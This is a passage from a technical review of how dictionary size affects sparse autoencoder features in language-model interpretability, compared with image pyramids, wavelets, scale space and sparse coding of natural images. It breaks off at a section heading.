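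SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different features because they represent the same region of activation space with different directions. If the network represents many features within one plane, several sets of directions in that plane could reconstruct them about equally well, and the seed would determine which set the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

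In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from different seeds span much the same subspace. That subspace has an effective dimension of 450 to 500, out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. This is far less restrictive than a plane, so the simulation shows a possible cause of instability but doesn't show that this cause explains most of the instability.

The stability of latents seems to depend on what the network has learned. Few latents were stable in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. Measuring reproducibility therefore reveals a failure that description scores can miss.

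### The effect of sparsity

Even at a fixed dictionary size, the latents also change with the sparsity setting. In GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8% and reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. The variance explained by the SAEs rose from 86.2% to 90.2%. A researcher who wanted reproducible latents would choose 32 active latents over 80.

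Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show why that could be a mistake. They built a toy dataset with five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input had two on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a small component of the first. When they made the correlations negative, those latents picked up a negative component instead.

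This is hedging again, but here the SAE has enough latents and is allowed to activate too few of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only five active latents on a larger dataset with 50 features, 11 of them present on average. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Comparing reconstructions at equal sparsity, as researchers usually do, would therefore have favoured the wrong dictionary. An SAE allowed 18 active latents also learned mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct.

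Low L0 could thus make latents both reproducible and wrong, because the mixtures follow correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed. Song and colleagues recommend using consistency to choose *k*, arguing that it falls when *k* is too low or too high. If that worked for GPT-2, the right *k* would be 32 or lower, since consistency was still rising as *k* fell to 32, the lowest value tested.

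Chanin and Garriga-Alonso get a much higher estimate of the correct L0 for other models. They measure how much the decoder directions overlap on average, because mixing the same features into many latents makes those directions more alike. In the toy data, this overlap was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 were also the best at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

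Their measure is better at ruling out low L0 values than at picking the best one, since the overlap in one Gemma layer hardly changed over a wide range of L0. In another layer, some latents seemed to become cleaner at an L0 of 750 while others became more mixed. A dictionary may have no single correct L0, and there may be no single correct dictionary size either.

### The coastline test

The number of latents might level off even if individual latents vary between runs. The number leveled off for the small parity network in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* when the L1 penalty was at least 0.1.

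That coastline test doesn't count latents directly. It takes each latent's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation over a dataset and computes the number of "effective features" as

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Ten latents with equal shares give *F* = 10. Splitting one of them into two equal halves raises *F* by about 7%, but splitting a latent with a share of 0.01% in the same way raises it by only 0.007%. *F* can therefore level off while the dictionary continues to gain rare latents. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active, but the measure gave 5,600 effective features.

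The plateau is also weak evidence about language models, because nobody knows in advance how many features they have. The parity tasks have no long tail of rare features for a larger dictionary to find. We also can't transfer the threshold of 0.1 to language models, because the effect of an L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations.

### Feature manifolds

Splitting might also continue because some features vary continuously. For example, a network could represent the time of year as a position on a circle, with December next to January. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. An SAE can cover the circle with many latents that each fire on a short arc, since no single latent is shaped like a circle.

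Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether this could use up a dictionary. They trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until the circle had dozens. In a real dictionary, those latents might otherwise have represented rarer features.

Their model treats training as a decision about how to divide *N* latents among the features. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *p*ᵢ and gets *n*ᵢ latents, the expected loss is

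$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. If a feature is simply present or absent, it needs only one latent, and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the *N* most common features.

For manifolds, the model assumes that *L*ᵢ falls as *n*ᵢ to the power −β. A small β means that extra latents remain useful for a long time. The model also assumes that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), so a large α means that features quickly become rare. In the best division, one more latent would save the same amount wherever it went, which gives

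$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to *N*. A dictionary ten times as large finds ten times as many.
- If β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The number of features found grows only as *N* to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large finds about 6.3 times as many.

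A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated one very common manifold alongside ordinary features that need one latent each. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, only 3 million of the dictionary's 100 million latents represented ordinary features, and the other 97 million represented the manifold.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has measured α or β for a language model. The model also assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, assumptions that absorption and superposition violate. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts get latents first, but this doesn't show whether real SAEs behave this way, since the model predicts the same order in either case.

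The most reassuring evidence comes from toy manifolds whose points vary in both direction and distance from the origin. The SAEs did not keep using more latents to cover these manifolds, and the loss levelled off early. This may be another case of the encoder limitation Till described, in which a latent meant for a weak activation also fires on strong activations in other directions. If real features vary in strength in the same way, manifolds may take up few latents.

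### Rules for choosing a size

Researchers most often choose a dictionary size by looking at reconstruction loss, which tends to fall as a power of the number of latents. They can use this scaling law to predict how much a larger dictionary would reduce the loss and decide whether that is worth the extra computation. But a power law has no natural stopping point. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, every doubling cuts the loss by about 7%, whatever the starting size.

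Scaling laws also don't show what the new latents represent. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the loss follows a power law whether new latents capture new features or are allocated to common manifolds. The exponent is α in the first case and β in the second, but we can't tell from a fitted curve which one we have measured.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well before its latents stop changing with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction at 25 million was already very close to that at 500 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, the share of a BatchTopK SAE's latents that matched those of the 500-million SAE was 2% at 5 million, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

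This experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't test the effect of changing the random seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. With different seeds, the agreement might have been lower still.

Description length gives a reason to stop enlarging the dictionary, which reconstruction alone does not. *Interpretability as Compression* applies this idea to SAEs by preferring the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits at a given accuracy. Naming one latent takes 14 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 and 16 bits in one of 65,536. If the smaller dictionary needs 64 active latents per input to reach that accuracy, naming them takes 896 bits. Leaving aside the bits for the activation values, the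 larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs fewer than 56 active latents per input.

Description lengths can only be compared fairly between SAEs that reconstruct about equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this requirement makes the method hard to use, and that the method doesn't work for choosing L0 at a fixed dictionary size. Minimizing description length favors efficient codes, which match the network's features only if those features are the most efficient way to describe its activations. Peng and colleagues' theorem connects the shortest description to a unique dictionary, but only under assumptions that include exact reconstruction.

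Some researchers look instead at the error that remains, which they call "dark matter". Michaud and colleagues mention two possible causes. The network may have a huge number of very rare features, or it may represent some information in a form that SAEs aren't designed to capture. A larger dictionary would help with rare features but might do little to capture the other information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that part of the error is non-linear, which favours the second explanation for that part.

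The two causes are hard to tell apart from the loss curve. If the error falls with an exponent of 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many latents, so over the range of dictionary sizes that is practical to test, the error may look much as if it has stopped falling. Removing the error also wouldn't show that an SAE had found the true features, since a dictionary with one latent per datapoint would have almost no error on its training data.

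## How do image pyramids, wavelets and scale space handle resolution?

Long before SAEs existed, vision researchers faced a choice similar to that of dictionary size. To find structure in an image, a program usually has to blur away some detail, and what it finds depends on how much it blurs. *The Structure of Images* (Koenderink, 1984) gives the example of a treetop, which doesn't exist at the scale of a leaf or a forest. To find one, we might search regions about 10 metres across and ignore anything smaller than about 10 centimetres. Someone who doesn't know what an image contains doesn't know which sizes to choose.

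### The Laplacian pyramid

Burt and Adelson (1983), in *The Laplacian Pyramid as a Compact Image Code*, wanted to compress images. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so storing each one separately wastes space. Their method stores a smaller, blurred copy and the differences needed to restore the detail:

1. Blur the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.
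2. Subsample it by keeping every second value.
3. Predict the original by expanding the smaller copy to full size, filling the gaps by interpolation.
4. Store the difference between the original and the prediction.

The same steps then apply to the smaller copy, and so on. In one dimension, the blur uses five weights: ¼ − *a*/2, ¼, *a*, ¼ and ¼ − *a*/2. With *a* = 0.5, the outer two are zero and the others are ¼, ½ and ¼. Here is one round on a row of nine pixels with an edge in it, treating the row as mirrored at both ends:

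| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Original | 8, 8, 8, 8, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 |
| Blurred and subsampled | 8, 8, 20, 24, 24 |
| Prediction | 8, 8, 8, 14, 20, 22, 24, 24, 24 |
| Difference | 0, 0, 0, −6, 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 |

The 20 in the second row is 8/4 + 24/2 + 24/4. The prediction has the five blurred values in every second position and the average of the two neighboring values in each gap. Adding the difference to the prediction recovers the original exactly. This would work with any blur, because the decoder makes the same prediction from the same stored values, though a worse blur would make the differences larger.

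A second round reduces 8, 8, 20, 24, 24 to 8, 18, 24. Expanding these three values gives 8, 13, 18, 21, 24, and subtracting that from the five values leaves differences of 0, −5, 2, 3, 0. The pyramid now consists of the three blurred values and both rows of differences. To rebuild the pixels, the decoder expands the three values and adds the second row of differences to recover the five, then expands those and adds the first row of differences.

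That makes 17 numbers for nine pixels. For long rows the total approaches twice the number of pixels, since each level is half as long as the one before. In an image, subsampling halves both the width and the height, so each level has about a quarter as many values as the last, and the total relative to the original is

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac1{16} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\frac14} = \frac43$$

The pyramid therefore holds a third more numbers than the image. It still saves space because most of the differences are close to zero and take few bits to store. People also barely notice contrast errors in fine detail, so Burt and Adelson could round the finest levels coarsely. One portrait went from 8 bits per pixel to 1.58. The rounding caused all of the loss, and the portrait looked almost the same from five image widths away.

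Each level of differences approximates the Laplacian of a blurred image. The Laplacian is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, and it is large in magnitude where a spot is much lighter or darker than its surroundings.

### Wavelets

The levels of a Laplacian pyramid overlap in what they represent. As Mallat (1989), in *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition*, points out, this makes it hard to know whether similar details at two levels reflect the image or the redundancy of the method. Orthogonal wavelets remove the redundancy. They describe a signal with copies of a single function ψ, stretched by powers of two and shifted along the signal:

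$$\psi_{j,n}(x) = \sqrt{2^{\,j}}\;\psi(2^{\,j}x - n)$$

Raising *j* by one makes the copy half as wide, and changing *n* moves it. The factor in front keeps its norm at 1. The simplest example is the Haar wavelet, which is 1 on the first half of an interval, −1 on the second half and zero elsewhere. Haar copies of the same width don't overlap. A narrower copy that overlaps a wider one lies entirely within one of its halves, where the wider copy is constant, so the positive and negative parts of their product cancel. All the copies are therefore orthogonal.

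The Haar transform takes pixels in pairs and records each pair's average and half the difference between its two values. It then does the same to the averages, and so on. The half-differences are the wavelet coefficients, apart from a fixed scaling at each level. Eight pixels give four fine coefficients, two middle ones, one coarse one and an overall average, for a total of eight numbers.

| Row of pixels | Fine | Middle | Coarse | Average |
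|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −8 | 16 |
| 8, 8, 8, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 0, −8, 0, 0 | −4, 0 | −6 | 18 |

For images, Mallat uses three wavelets, which respond mainly to horizontal edges, vertical edges and corners respectively. Each level adds three detail images, each a quarter of the original's size at the first level and a sixteenth at the second. As a fraction of the original's size, the detail images total 3 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 1, so the transform needs no more numbers than the image has pixels.

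The Haar wavelet jumps abruptly between values, but Mallat describes smoother functions whose shifted and rescaled copies are also orthogonal to one another. Researchers designed all of these functions in advance, whereas they later used sparse coding to learn wavelet-like dictionaries from images.

### What the steerable pyramid gains from redundancy

The two rows in the Haar table contain the same edge, one pixel apart. In the first row, only the coarse coefficient is nonzero, while in the second, every level has a nonzero coefficient. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, showed the same sensitivity to shifts with a smoother wavelet. They started with a signal identical to one of the wavelets, so only one coefficient was nonzero. When they moved the signal by one sample, nonzero coefficients appeared at all three levels.

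An orthogonal wavelet transform is complete and has no redundancy, but its description of an object depends on where the object falls on the sampling grid. Simoncelli and colleagues therefore propose a property they call shiftability. If a transform is shiftable in position, the coefficients at one level determine the coefficient at that level for any position, including positions between samples. Information about an object then stays at the same level when the object moves. Shiftability in position requires more samples than an orthogonal transform allows, so the transform must be overcomplete. They also define shiftability for orientation and scale.

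The steerable pyramid, which Simoncelli and Freeman (1995), in *The Steerable Pyramid*, describe in its later form, applies this to position and orientation. At each level it has *k* filters, which are rotated copies of one another. They are steerable, meaning that a weighted sum of their responses gives the response of the same filter at any other angle. The simplest case uses two first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical:

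$$\partial_\theta = \cos\theta\,\partial_x + \sin\theta\,\partial_y$$

At 30 degrees, the response is 0.87 times the horizontal derivative plus 0.5 times the vertical one. Two filters are therefore enough to compute the response at any angle, whether or not an edge lines up with either of them.

With *k* orientations at every level, the pyramid has 4*k*/3 times as many coefficients as the image has pixels, or about 5.3 times for *k* = 4. Simoncelli and Freeman acknowledge that this is the method's main disadvantage. In return, the filters produce almost no aliasing (distortion from sampling too sparsely), and the coefficients change predictably when an object moves or turns. An SAE is also overcomplete, but its training objective doesn't require the extra latents to be related to one another in this way.

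### Scale space

Pyramids and wavelets change resolution by factors of two. In *Scale-Space Filtering*, Witkin (1983) varies it continuously by blurring a one-dimensional signal with Gaussians (bell curves) of every width. He stacks the results into a surface, with position along one axis and the amount of blur along the other. According to the lecture notes *Linear Diffusion*, researchers in Japan had already invented the idea in the 1960s.

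Witkin starts from the problem that each amount of blur gives a different description of a signal and, for many tasks, none of them is the right one. He tries to organise these descriptions by tracking the signal's inflection points, where its slope is steepest or shallowest. As the blur decreases, new inflection points can appear in pairs, but existing ones generally can't disappear. Each new pair splits an interval between two existing points into three, so the intervals form a tree that covers every scale. Bricken and colleagues' graph of SAE latents, by contrast, wasn't a tree.

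The Gaussian matters because some other blurs can create structure that wasn't in the original. Suppose we blur a pattern of light and dark stripes by averaging over a window three stripes wide. A window centred on a light stripe also covers the dark stripes on both sides, so the average is dark where the image was light. A Gaussian of any width makes the stripes fainter but never reverses them.

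Koenderink called such artefacts "spurious resolution" and ruled them out with a requirement he named causality, which says that anything visible at a coarse scale must have a cause at a finer one. Let *L*(*x*, *y*; *t*) be the brightness after an amount of blur *t*. At the peak of a light spot, more blur must lower the brightness, or the blurred image would contain a value with no source in the sharper one. At the bottom of a dark spot, it must raise the brightness. The Laplacian is negative at such a peak and positive at such a low point, so the change in brightness must have the same sign as the Laplacian. In an unknown image a peak could be anywhere, so Koenderink applies the rule everywhere. If the blur also treats all positions and directions alike, we can choose the scale parameter so that

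$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac12 \nabla^2 L$$

This is the heat equation, and solving it is equivalent to blurring the image with a Gaussian. The factor of ½ makes *t* the variance of the Gaussian, so its standard deviation is √*t*.

Causality guarantees that blurring an image doesn't make existing peaks brighter or low points darker. Koenderink says that blurring also can't increase the number of spots, which is true in one dimension but not always in an image. For example, a narrow ridge of brightness can climb steadily from a small hill to a larger one, so that there is only one peak. Blurring lowers the ridge faster than the hills and can leave the small hill as a second peak.

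### Letting the image choose the scale

Scale space contains every level of blur but doesn't show which levels matter. Witkin used stability to pick a description from the tree, because he noticed that the intervals that persist over a wide range of scales tend to be the ones people see at first glance. He supported this with a handful of example signals but no controlled study of viewers. Peng and colleagues use a similar idea when they search for latents that persist in every larger dictionary.

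Lindeberg (1998), in *Feature Detection with Automatic Scale Selection*, instead looks for the scale at which a feature detector responds most strongly. Blurring weakens raw derivatives, so their strongest response would usually be at the finest scale. Lindeberg compensates by multiplying the Laplacian by *t*.

A Gaussian blob shows how this works. Suppose the blob has variance *t*₀ and total brightness 1. Variances add when we blur one Gaussian with another, so after blurring by *t* the blob has variance *t*₀ + *t*. At its centre, the Laplacian is −1/(π(*t*₀ + *t*)²), and the size of the normalised response is

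$$R(t) = \frac{t}{\pi\,(t_0+t)^2}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{t_0-t}{\pi\,(t_0+t)^3}$$

The response rises while *t* is below *t*₀ and falls afterwards, so it peaks at *t* = *t*₀. The detector finds the blob's size without anyone having to supply it. Without the factor *t*, the response would be strongest with no blur at all, whatever the size of the blob. The table shows the normalised response for two blobs, each with a brightness of 1 at its centre before blurring:

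| Blur *t* | Blob with *t*₀ = 4 | Blob with *t*₀ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 4 | **0.50** | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.32 | **0.50** |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Both blobs reach the same maximum, so size gives neither an advantage. A detector fixed at *t* = 4 would rank the smaller blob higher. Lindeberg saw this bias in a test image, where the strongest responses at a fixed scale came from small spots under slight blur and from large spots under heavy blur. In a photograph of a sunflower field, the ratio of the scales selected for two flowers roughly matched the ratio of their diameters.

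The researcher still has to choose what to measure, and the choice affects which scale is selected. For a blob with variances of 4 and 16 along its two axes, the Laplacian gives a scale of about 7, while the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, another blob detector Lindeberg considers, gives 8. The Laplacian response can also peak at two scales, as it did when Lindeberg added two perpendicular waves and one wave's frequency was more than about 2.4 times the other's. He presents scale selection as a rule to use when no other information is available, and says that researchers must test its usefulness on each kind of problem.

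### Three policies for scale

One policy is to keep every scale, as the pyramids and Witkin's tree do. This avoids having to choose, but Witkin warns that computing descriptions at many scales only adds to the data unless something relates them. A second policy is to set the scale by hand, which is reasonable for someone looking for treetops, but the setting may need adjusting for other images. The third policy, Lindeberg's, is to select the scale from the data, which requires a response that is comparable across scales.

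All three policies use a known operation to get from one scale to the next. Blurring and subsampling turn each level of a Gaussian pyramid into the next, and stretching turns a fine wavelet into a coarser one. In scale space, blurring with a Gaussian of variance 4 and then one of variance 12 gives the same image as blurring once with variance 16. So even a scale chosen by hand for one image has a meaning beyond that image, and anyone can compute how the description changes at a coarser scale.

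Separately trained SAEs have no such link, because no known operation computes a smaller dictionary from a larger one. A given number of latents also doesn't correspond to the same level of detail in every layer or model, whereas a given variance corresponds to the same blur in every image. Researchers treat dictionary size as a free parameter, without knowing whether activations have anything comparable to a scale axis.

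## How does dictionary size change what sparse coding learns from images?

Sparse coding learns its dictionary from images, whereas pyramids and wavelets use fixed filters. As with an SAE, the researcher chooses how many elements the dictionary has. Each element is a small picture, so we can see directly how the dictionary changes as it grows. With a language model, researchers instead have to infer a latent's meaning from the texts that activate it.

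### Learning from patches of photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to light and dark bars of a particular position, orientation and width. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a preference for sparse codes was enough to produce filters of this kind. They took 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery and approximated each patch *I* by a weighted sum of elements φᵢ. Leaving out a scaling constant, training lowers the loss

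$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The elements correspond to an SAE's decoder directions, and the coefficients *a*ᵢ to its activation values. But the coefficients can be negative, so one element can represent both a light bar on a dark background and a dark bar on a light one. The function *S* penalizes a few large coefficients less than many small ones. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of *S* and got similar results. One was the absolute value, which gives the L1 penalty.

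For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients for the current elements, then adjusts the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error. The 192 elements started as random numbers and settled into a stable set after about 400,000 patches. Most of them consisted of a few light and dark stripes confined to a small part of the patch. Later papers compare these patterns to Gabor functions, which are waves that fade with distance from a centre. Together the elements covered the patch at many orientations and several spatial scales, although the loss has no term for edges or scale.

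The stripes seem to come from the photographs rather than from the algorithm. When Olshausen and Field ran the same algorithm on artificial images built from single pixels, gratings or overlapping Gabor functions, it recovered the components they had used.

### Inference as a search

An SAE computes its code in one pass. Olshausen and Field instead let the coefficients influence one another until they settle:

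$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\lambda S'(a_i)$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the projection of the patch onto element *i*, and *C*ᵢⱼ is the overlap between elements *i* and *j*. An active element therefore reduces the input to any element that overlaps with it.

Suppose two dictionary elements of length 1 have an overlap of 0.6, and the patch is exactly the first element. The projections are 1 and 0.6. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the first coefficient is 0.9. That leaves the second element with an input of 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06, which is below the penalty, so its coefficient stays at zero. An encoder that only projected the patch onto the elements would need to subtract 0.6 from both projections to bring the second to zero, which would reduce the first to 0.4.

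An SAE's separate encoder weights reduce this problem but generally can't remove it when the dictionary is overcomplete. The follow-up paper *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) points out that a sparse code in such a dictionary uses only the elements needed to represent an image, so the coefficients aren't a linear function of the image.

Sparse coding is much closer than an SAE to the ideal code that Dorrell's theory assumes, so the image experiments show more directly what the objective favours as the dictionary grows.

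### From 100 elements to 1,000

When a dictionary is only slightly overcomplete, extra elements mostly fill gaps between the existing ones. *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* (Lewicki and Olshausen, 1999) compared dictionaries of 144 and 288 elements for 12 × 12-pixel patches. Nearly all the elements in both were Gabor-like, and their average shape hardly changed. The larger dictionary sampled position, orientation and scale more densely.

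The extra elements were all medium- or fine-scale. The number of medium-scale elements rose from 23 to 78 and the number of fine-scale ones from 117 to 206, but both dictionaries had four in the coarsest band. That band probably gained none because a full wave in it is more than 13 pixels long and doesn't fit in the patch.

Ten years later, Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) went much further in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*. After filtering, each 256-pixel image patch had about 100 independent dimensions, so 100 elements made a complete dictionary. Its elements formed a single cluster. A typical element responded to orientations spanning about 40 degrees and spatial frequencies (the fineness of its stripes) spanning about 1.5 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency.

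They then trained dictionaries 2.5, 5 and 10 times as large, each with 10%, 5% or 1% of the elements active on average. As the dictionary grew or the code became sparser, the single cluster broke up. The largest dictionary, with 1,024 elements and 1% of them active, contained three distinct kinds:

| Kind | Appearance | Range of orientations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridges | Long, thin lines or contours | Narrow | Fairly even across positions and orientations |
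| Blobs | Round spots of several sizes | All | Fairly even across the patch, at the finest scale |
| Gratings | Repeated stripes | Narrow | Apparently patchy |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because the number of active elements and the unexplained variance also changed. The complete dictionary used about 20 elements per patch and left 8% of the variance unexplained, while the largest used about 10 and left around 15%. Across the nine larger dictionaries, the unexplained share ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Holding the percentage of active elements fixed doesn't isolate dictionary size either, since 10% is 25 elements in the smallest of the nine and about 100 in the largest.

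Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, compared dictionaries at equal reconstruction quality. New kinds of element again appeared as overcompleteness approached ten. The coefficients of the more diverse dictionaries had a lower L1 norm and fell off more steeply, so a few large coefficients contributed more of the reconstruction.

We would expect a larger dictionary to reach a lower L1, because it could include all the elements of a smaller one and do at least as well. Removing noise from images is a more independent test, since the training objective doesn't directly reward it. Higher overcompleteness brought modest gains on this test.

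### New kinds or finer versions?

Ridges could be refinements of the older elements. They are longer than typical Gabor-like elements and respond to a narrower range of orientations, as we would expect from feature splitting. Blobs are harder to explain this way, because splitting an oriented element into narrower versions wouldn't produce one with no orientation. Like blobs, the earthquake latents in the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had no obvious parent in the smallest dictionary.

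Olshausen and colleagues suggest that ridges represent edges and contours, while blobs represent corners, junctions and the ends of lines. A long edge running through a blob may have a large projection onto it, but the search leaves the blob inactive if a ridge fits better. So a blob's coefficient indicates more than something light or dark in its area. Their interpretation is plausible given the elements' shapes, but they did not test it on labelled corners or junctions.

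A complete dictionary can already represent any filtered patch, so a blob must be a weighted sum of the old elements. One blob can replace several of those elements. In that sense blobs are compositions, even though they look like a new kind of element. Nobody has traced individual image elements across dictionary sizes as Leask and colleagues did for SAE latents, so we don't know which older elements the blobs replace.

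The new kinds of element also depend on the objective. Olshausen and colleagues trained a second type of dictionary on films of nature. Each element was a pair of patterns with a shared amplitude, which shows how strongly the feature is present, and a phase, which shows where it lies between the two patterns. The loss penalised amplitudes that changed quickly from frame to frame. These elements stayed Gabor-like up to fourfold overcompleteness, the highest tried, with no ridges or blobs. They suspect that the more diverse elements are poorly suited to representing moving images smoothly. The comparison is partial because the film dictionaries never reached the tenfold overcompleteness at which the new kinds were clearest.

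### How many elements do the images justify?

Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2007), in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, chose the number of dictionary elements by Bayesian model comparison, which compares how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the model's possible parameter values. A larger dictionary can fit more datasets but must spread its probability over all of them, so extra elements lower the probability of the observed data unless they improve the fit enough to compensate.

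Calculating this for every dictionary size would have taken too long, so the researchers started with more elements than they expected to need and gave each one a prior that favours small values. During training, they estimated how strongly that prior should apply to each element, and elements that contributed too little shrank to zero.

Berkes and colleagues applied this method to 9 × 9-pixel patches reduced to 36 dimensions, starting with 108 elements. In 20 runs at different levels of sparsity, the dictionary that remained had only 1 to 1.3 times as many elements as dimensions, or at most about 47. A separate calculation favoured very sparse codes, but the sparser models kept only slightly more elements. They conclude that highly overcomplete models of this type may overfit.

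On artificial data from dictionaries up to twice overcomplete, the method recovered the correct size. It underestimated dictionaries that were 2.5 to 3 times overcomplete, but those estimates were still far above the 1.3 it gave for photographs. The low figure for photographs is therefore unlikely to be just a failure to detect extra elements.

However, the artificial data followed the model's assumptions, and photographs may not. The model assumes that elements are active independently and that their coefficients follow a Student-t distribution, which allows occasional extreme values. Berkes and colleagues doubt that the Student-t is the best choice. Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge (2012), in *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler*, learned the distribution from photographs and found it was closer to "spike-and-slab", in which most coefficients are almost zero and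 the rest spread over a wide range. Patches of 9 × 9 pixels also leave little room for long ridges.

Lewicki and Olshausen had found a similar disadvantage for larger dictionaries. For 8 × 8-pixel patches, doubling the size of a complete dictionary raised the estimated code length from 4.69 to 6.28 bits per pixel. A second estimate, based on the distribution of the coefficients, rose from 4.11 to 6.81. They attribute these increases to the assumption that coefficients are independent, which becomes less accurate as more elements overlap.

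Both studies therefore evaluate a dictionary together with a model of how its coefficients behave. If that model is poor, the best size under it could be too small. Neuron counts suggest much larger dictionaries. *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection* (Turner, Berkes and Sahani, 2008) cites a ratio of between 100 and 300 for the primary visual cortex. But neurons may do more than represent image patches sparsely, so we can't infer from their number how many elements the patches require.

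### Edges from a dictionary that is too small

In *Sparse coding in practice*, Chennubhotla and Jepson use simulated two-pixel images to show when overcompleteness is necessary. Each image represents a small window placed at random on a picture. The two pixels have about the same brightness when the window falls inside one object, but they vary independently when it straddles an edge. On a graph with one axis per pixel, the images form three arms, one along the diagonal and one along each axis.

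A complete dictionary has only two elements for these three components. When the researchers trained one, its elements ended up at right angles to each other and looked like edge detectors, and each mixed more than one component. A dictionary of three elements recovered all three components.

The same thing happened with rows of five pixels containing at most one edge. An edge can fall in four places, and each place needs one component for the pixels on its left and one for those on its right. A row without an edge needs one more. For *N* pixels the total is

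$$2(N-1)+1$$

which is 9 when *N* is 5. Nine elements recovered the components, while five gave mostly edge-like mixtures. Even this very simple world needs a dictionary almost twice as large as the number of pixels.

These mixtures resemble feature hedging in SAEs with too few latents, so some of the edge-like elements in small dictionaries for photographs may also be mixtures. Mixing can't fully explain the edges, since ridges were common even at tenfold overcompleteness.

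### Hands and faces

A third test used three objects at fixed positions, which sometimes hid parts of one another. Their visible parts formed seven components in a four-dimensional space. Without preprocessing, the algorithm found four nonzero elements and isolated only the background. When Chennubhotla and Jepson reduced the data to four dimensions and then trained eight elements, they recovered all seven components, and the eighth element went to zero.

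They conclude that sparse coding can fail unless researchers first restrict the data to the right subspace. But the two runs used different algorithms. The first used independent component analysis, which learns as many elements as there are input dimensions and can return only four nonzero ones for data like these. The second used an overcomplete dictionary, so the improvement could come from the additional elements, the preprocessing or both.

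Their test on real images used photographs of a hand making about six gestures. These images have structure at several scales because the whole hand varies together and individual fingers also move separately. The researchers reduced the images to ten dimensions and trained dictionaries with 11 and 16 elements. Both produced patterns that stretched across the whole image, with alternating light and dark regions that didn't correspond to fingers.

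A much larger dictionary might have done better, but the data may also have been unsuitable. The two-pixel images had clear arms for sparse coding to find, but plots of the hand data showed none. The evidence on faces, from a thesis by Marian Bartlett, is weaker still. Bartlett used independent component analysis and obtained elements that looked like whole faces, although some of the corresponding filters resembled facial features.

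Chennubhotla and Jepson propose making the dictionary elements sparse instead of the coefficients, so that each element covers few pixels unless the data show correlations over a wider area. On images of hands and faces, this produced broad elements for large-scale variation and local ones for fine detail. The method directly rewards local elements, so finding them is not independent evidence that the images consist of such parts. Still, the result shows that the scales in a dictionary depend on where the researcher applies the sparsity penalty as well as on the number of elements.

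### A wavelet pyramid that learns its filters

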